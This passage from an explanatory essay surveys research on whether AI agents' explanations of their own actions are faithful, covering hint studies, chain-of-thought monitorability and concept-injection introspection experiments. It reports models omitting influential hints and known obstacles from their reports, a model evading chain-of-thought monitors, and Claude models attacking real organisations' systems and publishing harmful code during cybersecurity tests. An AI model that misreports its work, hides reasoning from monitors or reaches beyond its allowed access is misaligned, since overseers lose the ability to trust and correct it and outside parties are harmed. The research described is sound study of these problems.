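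They took this as a possible sign that people also make up explanations of their real choices. The inference is weak, because explanations with similar wording can come from different sources. A witness who remembers an accident and one who imagined it may describe it in the same words.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with 30 people but questioned them differently after some choices. An interviewer helped them to recall the moment of choosing in detail, asking what they had looked at first and what happened next, and never asking why. These interviews took between 17 and 45 minutes. People detected the swap in 20 of 25 trials with such guidance, compared with 16 of 48 without it. (Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different totals.)

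The improvement is large, but its cause is uncertain. The interviewer knew which faces were swapped. The guided participants also spent the interview recalling the original face while the photograph lay face down, whereas the others saw the wrong face immediately. The guidance clearly helped people remember what they had chosen, but that doesn't establish that it gave them access to the causes of their choice.

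People may also notice the swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 64 people, using a computer instead of a card trick and swapping eight of 30 choices. Afterwards, they explained the manipulation and asked people to pick out the swapped pairs. People identified 115 of the 138 colour photograph swaps they hadn't mentioned at the time, but only 20 of the 68 face swaps. Those who had kept quiet often said that they thought they had pressed the wrong key, or that the swap was part of the experiment. People who knowingly made up reasons for a picture they hadn't chosen were not confabulating, because they didn't believe what they said.

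The results for faces weaken the original effect less. Judging by how often people picked out pairs that the computer hadn't swapped, guessing could account for about six of the 20 correct identifications. But people's pupils widened at the swaps they never identified, so they may have noticed some of these and forgotten them. Grassi and colleagues also accept that people may respond differently to a card trick.

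Choice blindness probably does occur, but less often than the first experiments suggested. Those experiments had people choose quickly between strangers' faces, a choice most people have little reason to care about. In a study that Grassi and colleagues cite, children noticed about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate.

### Three standards for any agent

An agent can know what it is doing, what consideration it acted on, and what caused its choice. It can know one of these without knowing another.

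People normally know what they are doing, as the man at the pump does, but not under every description, and not when the action isn't going as they intend. The billing agent would meet this standard if it could correctly say which file it was changing, say what the change was for, and stop claiming that purpose once it learned that the change couldn't achieve it.

Knowing the consideration one acted on is harder. According to *Reasons for action* (Wiland 2015), people who act for a reason typically know that reason in a distinctively first-personal way. None of the experiments refutes this for decisions that people care about and have thought through, but the case of P.S. shows that a person can completely fail to know their reason without realising it. For the billing agent's closing message to meet this standard, the agent must have made the edit because of the short months. It isn't enough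 that short months are a good reason for the edit, or that the agent would cite them on reading the code again.

People often fail to know the causes of their choices. The shoppers didn't know that position affected their choices, and the engineer may never connect the rejected edit with her missed lunch. This doesn't mean they acted for no reason or didn't know what they were doing, so it would be unfair to deny that a machine knows why it acts merely because it can't list every cause of its behaviour. An unrecognised cause can still do harm, for example if an agent checks its work less carefully whenever the person making the request is rude. Such causes should be easier to find in a machine, because researchers can run the same session again with only the rude words changed. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't rearrange the stockings and have a shopper choose again with no memory of the first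 arrangement.

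## Are a model's explanations of its own actions true?

Researchers can also test whether a model's explanation is true by rerunning a session with one factor added or removed. They check whether the model's choice changes and whether its explanation mentions that factor. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its stated reasons match what caused the behaviour.

Suppose the billing agent can choose between two acceptable repairs, and in 1,000 sessions it chooses the first 600 times. Researchers then add a comment to the repository in which a senior developer recommends the second repair. When they rerun those 600 sessions, the agent switches to the second repair in 200 of them. Its closing message mentions the comment in 50 of those 200 sessions, so it seems to report the influence 25% of the time.

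But models usually choose their words partly at random, so the agent would have switched repairs in some sessions even without the comment. To estimate how many, the researchers rerun the 600 sessions without it. If the agent switches in 80 of them, the comment probably caused only about 120 of the 200 switches. If all 50 mentions belong to those 120, the agent reports the comment's influence 42% of the time. If the mentions are spread evenly over the 200 switches, the rate is still 25%. The researchers can't tell from these counts which switches the comment caused, but running each session many times would help. If the agent picks the second repair in 2% of a session's runs without the comment and 95% with it, the comment almost certainly caused any one switch in that session.

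An agent might also cite the comment whenever there is one, even in sessions where the comment made no difference. Parcalabescu and Frank, cited in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), observe that such tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent, rather than how the model works inside. The objection is partly right. The reruns show that the comment changed the agent's choice, but not that the agent mentioned the comment for that reason. The agent may only have guessed, as people do, that a senior developer's advice would matter.

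### Hints that models use without saying so

Turpin and colleagues used this method on language models in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they put misleading cues into prompts, such as an answer that a supposed expert had suggested. The cues regularly changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention the cues and gave other reasons for the new answers.

Those models wrote out their working because the prompt told them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two models trained to reason at length before answering, by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its working 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The most worrying result for a coding agent is that when reinforcement learning made models rely on hints more, they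 still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on twelve models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor, and another claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. The five hints that consisted of added text produced 10,276 switches. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the written reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 7,161 of these, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

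This doesn't show that models have become more candid since the earlier study. DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both studies, scoring 39% in the earlier one and 74.8% in Young's. But Young's hints were more explicit, and the studies may also have used different versions of the model and different standards for what counted as acknowledging a hint.

The measured rate of acknowledgment depends heavily on how strictly researchers define "acknowledge". Young also used a method that counted any working with certain keywords as an acknowledgment and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. For hints that cited the professor, this method gave a rate of 97.3%. The rate was 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the working depended on the hint. A model that writes "the professor says C, but let me check" and then argues for C could pass the first test and fail the second. The models seem to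 have nearly always mentioned the professor, but often without presenting the professor's opinion as their reason.

Young's rates don't account for answers that would have changed anyway. The sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, so the 186 switches it produced give a rough idea of how many such changes there were. If each of the other hints had 186 switches that it didn't cause, the overall acknowledgment rate could be as high as 77%. The correction matters most for the hint with the lowest rate, which claimed that the model had chosen the same answer in a previous conversation. Models acknowledged it in 35.5% of 650 switches, but the corrected rate could be about 50%.

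Models may mention a hint mainly when something about it seems wrong. In Young's study, they acknowledged the stolen answer key most often, 79.4% of the time. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If this pattern holds for coding agents, they are least likely to tell an engineer about influences that didn't seem wrong.

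### How a model adds 36 and 59

Hint tests can expose a factor that an explanation leaves out, but they can't show whether the steps it describes took place. Researchers have to look inside the network to check that. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does this by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

The model adds by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 tens.

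This explanation correctly shows that the answer is 95, but it is a false account of how the model found it. This is probably because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned how people describe the method from the many explanations in its training text. It developed its own way of adding because that helped it predict the answers, which didn't require it to describe how it added.

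It would be unfair to expect a model to describe its circuits, since people can't describe what their neurons do when they remember that 6 and 9 make 15. But the model made the mistake of describing steps it hadn't taken, like someone who remembered the answer but claimed to have counted on her fingers. This case is narrow, because the model answered a short question without writing any working. If it had first written "carry the 1", it might have used those words to reach 95, and the same explanation could then have been true.

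### Preferences that nobody could guess

The addition case suggests that models explain themselves by repeating what people usually say. To test whether models can do better, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained them to have preferences that common sense could not predict.

The researchers invented 100 choosers, each of whom was buying or choosing a different kind of thing. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat. Each chooser compared two options on five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight w between −100 and +100. The better option was the one with the higher score:

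score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each x is an attribute's value on a common scale. Take just two attributes, and suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −40. A flat with 0.9 for light and 0.8 for height scores 72 − 32, or 40. A darker flat with 0.5 for light and 0.1 for height scores 40 − 4, or 36. Macbeth therefore takes the first flat, in spite of its high ceilings.

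The researchers further trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 such choices for each chooser, without including the weights in the examples. They then had the models make new choices and used these to calculate the weights the models were actually using. They asked the models to report the weights in separate sessions, so the models had no choices of their own to look back on. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The original models, without the further training, scored 0.10 and −0.01 when asked to report the same weights.

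These reports were far better than guesses but quite inaccurate. When the researchers showed the models correct reports for half of the choosers and tested them on the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80. The models' reports also improved for 100 new choosers for whom they had learned no special preferences, with GPT-4o's correlation rising from 0.46 to 0.71. This second improvement is harder to interpret because nobody had made these choosers' weights random, so common sense may have guided both the choices and the reports.

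Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models found the weights by introspection. Training a model to choose in a certain way may have taught it, as a side effect, to give the matching report.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that accurate self-reports can emerge as a side effect of training, but sometimes late or not at all. Early in training, Qwen3-32B's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose well but never learned to report accurately.

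Atkinson and colleagues also distinguish an accurate report from a grounded one, which arises from the process it describes. They measured how much each part of the added training contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in models with inaccurate ones. Turning on only the parts that mattered most for one task also restored more of the other task in the accurate models. The groups overlapped, so the measure can't show whether a particular report is grounded. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right account through an unrelated process.

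### Tendencies that nobody described

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, had earlier tested models on broader tendencies. They trained models on examples of risky decisions without describing the models as risk-seeking. Then, without showing any examples, they asked, "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?" A typical answer, quoted in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), was "Risk-seeking".

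The model can't have copied this description from the examples, but it still may not have observed anything about itself. Wang and colleagues, whose work the same paper cites, got the effect with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations. The vector may make everything related to risk more prominent in the model, which would lead it both to pick the risky lottery and to write the word "risk". The description would then be true and share a cause with the behaviour, but the model would not have had to examine its own choices to produce it.

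*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that very small changes to a model are enough to produce such self-descriptions, and that the internal feature behind them is tied to one subject. The paper suggests that the model may be adopting a persona for that subject. This weakens any claim that the model knows its own character in general, but "risk-seeking" could still be an accurate description of its lottery choices.

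Betley's and Plunkett's experiments both concern general tendencies, but a closing message has to explain a single act. An agent might correctly report that it favours short repairs and still fail to notice that this time it followed the senior developer's comment.

### Omission, confabulation, rationalisation and lying

Suppose the comment did lead the agent to choose the second repair, but the agent gives speed as its only reason in its closing message. The message could be wrong in several ways, which need different remedies.

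An agent's explanation may be true but omit something that mattered. Researchers could test for this by making the second repair slower and running the session again. If the agent rejects that repair, speed was one of its reasons, and its message only left out the comment. Omissions can still mislead badly. An engineer who reads that all tests pass will draw the wrong conclusion if the agent leaves out that it couldn't run half of them. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as finding that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra "to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

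Confabulation is a sincere but false account, like the split-brain patient's story about the shovel. The agent's message would be better described as confabulation if changing the repair's speed made no difference to the agent's choice, and if researchers found no sign in its activations that it was treating the comment as its reason while writing the message. The addition case looks like confabulation, if it makes sense to call a model sincere.

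An agent rationalises when it starts with a preference and bends its reasons to fit. Researchers could test for this by changing the comment to recommend the first repair. If the agent praised speed when the comment favoured the faster repair, but now says that readability matters more, it is adjusting its standards to reach the recommended answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign is that a model answers yes both when asked whether X is larger than Y and when asked whether Y is larger than X, and argues differently each time. The paper concludes that models trained to reason at length are more faithful, but not entirely faithful. A rationalisation may be sincere, so it can also be a confabulation.

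The agent is lying only if it believes that the comment was its reason and says otherwise in order to mislead. Good evidence of this would be written reasoning or activations that represent the comment as the reason while the agent writes a message denying it. The evidence would be stronger if the agent admitted its reason to an engineer who approved of following the comment but denied it to one who would reject the work. Even then, a sceptic about machine intentions could say that the agent had only learned which words each reader rewards.

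Young's study shows why it matters to distinguish omission from lying. A keyword search found references to the hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned them in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. The prompt told the models to select an answer and didn't ask what had influenced them, so the omissions don't establish Young's suggestion that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. The omissions still mean that an engineer who reads only the final answer will miss the hint.

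### Does it help to write the reasons first?

The reasoning an agent writes before making an edit can influence that edit, because the network takes the text as input when it produces the edit. A closing message is written too late to have this effect. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that written reasoning should contain steps the model uses, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever reasoning helps the model reach a rewarded answer.

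A model's explanations of its own actions are not always true. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and the model could often still give the right answer. The effect of these changes varied greatly between tasks. When they made no difference, the model must have had another way to reach the answer.

A model's chain of thought is nonetheless a better guide to its behaviour than its later explanations. OpenAI measured this with 13 evaluations of "monitorability", which is how well an observer can predict a property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it used a hint. In almost every setting, another model that read the chain of thought predicted this substantially better than one that saw only actions and final answers. OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way. The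 new chain of thought that the models wrote before replying revealed more than the replies.

OpenAI's newer models have lost some of this advantage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes there. In tests with 750 to 1,250 tokens of reasoning, it followed instructions to modify its reasoning 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

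OpenAI reports finding no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and points out that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests in which Astra was told to evade them. But the system card, quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the decline also appears in OpenAI's standard evaluations.

A model may leave steps out of its written reasoning to hide them, or because it no longer needs to write them down. The Russian business outlet Инк describes an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which found that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their steps in detail. The researchers warned that the ability to alter a chain of thought doesn't prove an intention to deceive. In some tests, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at evading monitors. Much of the decline in detail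 is therefore more likely to come from models no longer needing to write out steps than from deception. Either way, people who rely on the written reasoning can't see the missing steps.

The engineer can test whether the billing agent's written reasoning affects its edit by changing the reasoning before the agent makes the edit. Suppose the agent wrote that the second repair is faster. If she changes "second" to "first" and the agent then chooses the first repair, the statement about speed guided the choice. But the agent may have written the original statement only because the senior developer's comment had already biased it towards the second repair. The reasoning would then be a cause of the edit but would still leave out the comment's influence.

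## Can a model observe its own internal states?

Checking an agent's explanation by rerunning its session many times is slow. Asking the agent would be much easier, if it could observe what goes on inside its own network. Suppose the billing agent finishes an edit and adds, "I'm not confident about this change." It may have reread the edit and seen that the new code ignores leap years, as the engineer could have done herself. Or the remark may reflect that the network came close to choosing a different edit, which nobody could find out by reading the code.

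Introspection means learning about one's own internal states through a process that starts from those states. Researchers disagree about how special this process must be, so two groups can study the same model and reach different conclusions about whether it introspects.

### Guessing one's own temperature

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose an undemanding definition of introspection. A model's report qualifies if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report.

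Many of the reports that models give about themselves are inaccurate. When Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and described its creative process, its description included reading the poem aloud several times. It couldn't have done so, and was most likely imitating how poets talk about their work.

Comșa and Shanahan's example of success concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The network gives each possible next token a score z, and the temperature T determines how the scores become probabilities:

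P(tokenᵢ) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If one word is nine times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is 81 times as likely at 0.5 and only about four times as likely at 1.5. Low temperatures therefore produce predictable text.

They asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low", because the sentence was simple and factual. At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and answered "high". The temperature had affected the sentence and the sentence had affected the answer, so both reports meet the definition. (Comșa and Shanahan chose these as illustrations, and Gemini's answers were not always right.)

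Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with the example of a man whose temperature is taken while he sleeps. If he wakes up, reads the thermometer and says that he has a fever, his report is accurate and the fever caused it, but he hasn't introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any method available to an outsider that takes the same amount of computation or less.

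They tested this on four models from OpenAI and Google. Some prompts asked for a factual sentence and others for a crazy one, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures in a video game). The models nearly always called their temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever it really was. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's, and they did not beat chance at either.

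These models fail by either definition because their reports weren't reliably accurate. The network can't detect the temperature setting directly, since software applies it after the network has computed its scores. But the network, unlike an outsider, has computed how likely each word was, so it could in principle detect that the software kept picking unlikely ones. The four models showed no sign of using this information.

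Song and colleagues' definition is more useful to an engineer, because she has no reason to ask for a report she could produce herself with as little computation. As an account of what introspection is, however, it oddly implies that an agent would stop introspecting if someone invented a probe that measured its confidence with very little computation, even though the agent itself hadn't changed. An advantage over outsiders seems better treated as evidence of introspection than as part of its definition.

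### Does a model predict itself better than others can?

In 2024 Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a different model that had learned from records of that behaviour, according to Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). Binder and colleagues had trained the models to make these predictions, and Comșa and Shanahan note that the effect was small and held only for short tasks.

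There is also a simpler explanation than self-observation. A model asked about its answer to a hypothetical question could work out the answer internally and then describe it. It would have an advantage over outsiders because it is the system in question, but it wouldn't have to represent anything about its own states.

In 2025, Song, Hu and Mahowald tested whether models can introspect about their judgements of language and found no evidence that they can. According to Atkinson and colleagues, models predicted themselves somewhat better than they predicted other models, but similarity between models largely explained the difference. If a very similar model can predict a model about as well as the model predicts itself, the model probably isn't using information that only it has. Lederman and Mahowald add that the models tested were fairly small.

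Tests that use activations directly can have the same weakness. Ji-An and colleagues sorted short descriptions of people's actions into two groups according to the activations they produced in a model. After seeing some labelled examples, the model could label new ones, which seems to require access to its activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) trained simple classifiers on the representations of the words alone, before the network had processed them. The classifiers did at least as well as the model, so the model could have learned the groups from the sentences. When the researchers used groups with no connection to meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always giving the more common label. The model may still have had access to its activations, since an arbitrary grouping may be hard to learn from a few examples, but these results remove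 the reason for thinking that it did.

### Injecting a concept

In all these tests, the model might infer its state from the text in front of it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey avoids this problem by creating the state himself, using a method called concept injection.

To find the pattern for bread, he gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations just before it answers. He does the same for many other words, averages the results and subtracts the average:

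v(bread) = a(bread) − average a(other words)

The numbers that remain form a vector, which should capture what is specific to bread. In a new conversation, Lindsey tells the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network. He then asks whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, he adds the bread vector to its activations h at one layer, multiplied by a strength α:

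h′ = h + αv(bread)

If a concept is injected too weakly, the model usually denies detecting anything. If the injection is too strong, the concept takes over the model's response, as when a model injected with "dust" said it saw a speck of dust.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection used the best layer and strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions with the answer "no" didn't make the model answer "yes" more often, so a general bias toward "yes" doesn't explain the successes.

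The model did much worse when nobody had told it about injections. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 42% of 50 trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. Only two of the 50 answers given after an injection suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report:

- **Accuracy.** The report describes the state correctly.
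- **Grounding.** If the state had been different, the report would have been different too.
- **Internality.** The model did not infer the state from text it had already written.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model represents the fact that it is in the state, and the report comes from that representation.

Gemini's temperature reports fail the internality requirement. Lindsey illustrates the last requirement, metacognitive representation, with a model that researchers stimulate so that it tends to say "love". If they ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because that word has become likely. His main experiment therefore asks a yes-or-no question. Making the word "bread" more likely does not in itself make "yes" more likely, so some further step must connect them. Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence of metacognitive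 representation.

Another of his experiments resembles the choice-blindness studies, in which people defended photographs they hadn't chosen. Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's answer where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. But when he also injected the bread vector into its activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer apparently depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. The billing agent would have to use its earlier activations in the same way to report why it made an edit. But the injection may have just worked like an earlier mention of bread, making the word seem less out of place without the model representing any intention.

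### Detecting something, but not what

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts and two large models with public weights, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model produced a false positive in the trials without an injection, 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. With an injection, Qwen's detection rate ranged from 3.6% to 53.9% depending on the layer, and Llama's from 4.3% to 31.7%. These rates exclude garbled and irrelevant answers. Neither model identified the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

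Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those answers were "apple". Apple was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models had partly recognised the injected concepts, their mistakes should have been related to them. Instead, the models named common, concrete and pleasant things.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a model can detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. When it names the right concept, it may do so because the vector is still pushing it towards that word. Three further results support this explanation:

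- Having the model say the concept word earlier in the conversation improved naming far more than detection.
- Stopping the injection before the model began to answer hardly changed detection, but at later layers it sharply reduced mentions of the concept.
- Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer. Right ones came later, after about 15 to 43 words depending on the layer.

This also casts doubt on part of Lindsey's result. He required the model to answer yes before naming the concept, but a model could meet that requirement by answering yes because something is unusual and then answering "bread" because the vector makes that word more likely. Lederman and Mahowald couldn't test Claude, which might work differently.

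The control questions weaken the claim of detection but do not refute it. At many layers, the injected models answered yes just as often when asked whether another model had received an injection. Even at a layer and strength where this didn't happen, Qwen answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so it probably does detect some injections, but the raw rates overstate how often.

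### The circuit behind "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how another open model, Gemma3-27B, arrives at its answer. Some features of the network, which the paper calls gates, are active by default and promote the answer "no". An injection activates many other features, each sensitive to a particular kind of disturbance. These features suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes".

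The researchers tested this by changing the gates directly. When a thought was injected, resetting the most important gates to their normal values cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also copied the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection, and the model then claimed to detect an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time. The model's report therefore depends on the gates whether or not a thought was injected.

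Before posttraining, Gemma's answer was yes about 40% of the time, with or without an injection. In OLMo-3.1-32B, a model with public training checkpoints, the ability to distinguish injection from no injection appeared with preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another. The training had nothing to do with introspection, and many different kinds of examples were enough to produce the effect.

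A model's denial is weak evidence that it detected nothing. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Posttraining may teach models to deny having thoughts, a habit that suppresses true reports as well as false ones. The paper also describes a study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised another model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%.

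Some states seem easier for a model to put into words than others. The researchers measured how strongly each concept's vector would favour the concept's own word if the vector went straight to the network's output. Concepts with higher scores tended to lie further along the direction that separates detected concepts from missed ones, with a correlation of 0.605. The measure doesn't fully explain detection, since swapping the rest of a concept's vector changed detection by a similar amount.

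A state can also affect what a model does without appearing in its reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a pattern of activations that they call a pain state, though the term leaves open whether the model feels anything. The state changed the model's behaviour. The researchers could decode it at the point where the answer forms, and they could train the model to name it without error. But with one exception, an excess of 2.2 percentage points, none of the questioning methods they tried produced more reports of pain than matched controls did. The information was available, so the lack of reports must have come from how the model used it before that training.

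### States that nobody injected

Success at detecting an added vector, such as one for bread, may reveal little about ordinary self-reports, because a working billing agent has no such vector added. The learned preferences that Atkinson and colleagues studied are closer to ordinary use. Models that reported their preferences accurately used more of the same parts for choosing and reporting than less accurate models did, possibly because of where the preferences are stored.

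A network computes its layers in order, so an earlier layer can't use what a later one produces. In the models with accurate reports, the added training mattered most at layer 38 of 64, both for choosing and for reporting. In the inaccurate models, it mattered most at layer 38 for reporting but at layer 49 for choosing. Their preferences may have been stored too late for the parts that produce reports to use them.

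To test this, Atkinson and colleagues retrained a smaller model that had learned to choose well but not to report accurately, this time changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate. This is good evidence that location matters, at least for simple preferences over five attributes. It also suggests that a model may misreport its preferences for reasons other than a general inability to report them.

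In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to report states that are easier to check. Proprioception is the sense that lets people know where their arms are without looking. Geiping distinguishes it from introspection because an observer can check a proprioceptive report against independent facts.

The clearest case involves models whose layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts. For each token, a component called a router selects a few of them. Geiping asked the models questions such as which expert the router in layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". In one model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess had a 1 in 256 chance of being right. Training changes the routing, so he took each correct answer from the network's current computation.

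The models learned to answer many such questions, including some about which words they had assigned high probability earlier in the text. They did not learn to report what share of its weight the router had given to the leading expert.

A model could answer questions about routing by learning which words usually go to which experts, without observing anything. Geiping discouraged this by giving less weight in training to answers that a simple word table could supply. When the routing changed during training, the models mostly reported the new routing. They failed a stricter test involving two nearly tied experts, where tiny rounding differences can decide which one is chosen even though the text is the same. These differences depend on whether the software processes a conversation alone or in a batch. The models usually named one of the two experts but did no better than chance at identifying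 which one had been chosen.

This failure matters because Geiping's definition of proprioception requires reports to change when the state changes but the text stays the same. The models might still observe their routing, but too coarsely to separate near ties. In another test, he forced the router to choose different experts, and accuracy stayed above chance except when the replacement for the top expert was completely random. This is some evidence that the reports depend on the actual routing, but a model that only knew which experts were plausible for a word might also beat chance when the replacement was one of those experts.

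### Does an alarm observe anything?

Singh and colleagues raise a deeper objection to concept injection. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a correct yes doesn't show which one the model detected. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when the researchers had told them to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt.

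The models' reports are therefore less specific than they sound. "I detect an injected thought" seems to mean little more than "something here is unusual". However, failing to identify the cause of a state is different from failing to observe it. A woman who feels hot may not know whether she has a fever or the room is too warm, but she still knows she feels hot.

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever one of its internal numbers passes a threshold could give an accurate, grounded and internal report without meeting this requirement. It doesn't represent its activations as its own, or as anything at all, and it could just as well beep as print the sentence. Even passing Singh and colleagues' harder test would not show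 that a model has a representation about another representation.

The gates in Gemma look a lot like this program, with many detectors connected to one switch. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) offers some evidence of a more elaborate process. Its models had to report the position of an injection, or say "none". When the researchers turned off the mechanism that distinguishes an injection from no injection, supplying the information about position did not restore the reports. This would not happen if the disturbance were connected directly to the word for its position. But a burglar alarm can also have two stages, a main switch and a display that shows which window is open, and that doesn't make its signal a representation of its own state.

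The objection shows that these experiments don't establish introspection in the strong sense, but not that models lack it. A system that represents its own states would also need detectors, and they might look just like Gemma's. It is more useful to ask what a model does with the signal besides report it. A person who realises she is exhausted may say so, but she also puts off a difficult decision, checks her sums again and doesn't assume that her colleague is exhausted too.

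Researchers could look for the same pattern in the billing agent by altering its activations so that it favours the second repair, without mentioning injections. An agent with only an alarm might answer correctly if asked about injected thoughts, but would otherwise recommend the second repair as confidently as before. An agent that represented the disturbance as its own should distrust its preference and test both repairs again. It should also identify whose judgement is in doubt. If the researchers instead altered another agent and showed the billing agent that agent's recommendation, the billing agent should doubt the recommendation only if it had evidence of the tampering, and should have no new reason to doubt itself.

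## Did AI agents that attacked real systems believe they were in a simulation?

Three Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems in 2026 during tests of their hacking skills, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026). Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to find secret information hidden on another machine. The prompt told the models that the exercise was a simulation and that they had no internet access, and it set no limits on where they could look. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

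Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. A model called Mythos 5 published harmful code on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as the fictional target.

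### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

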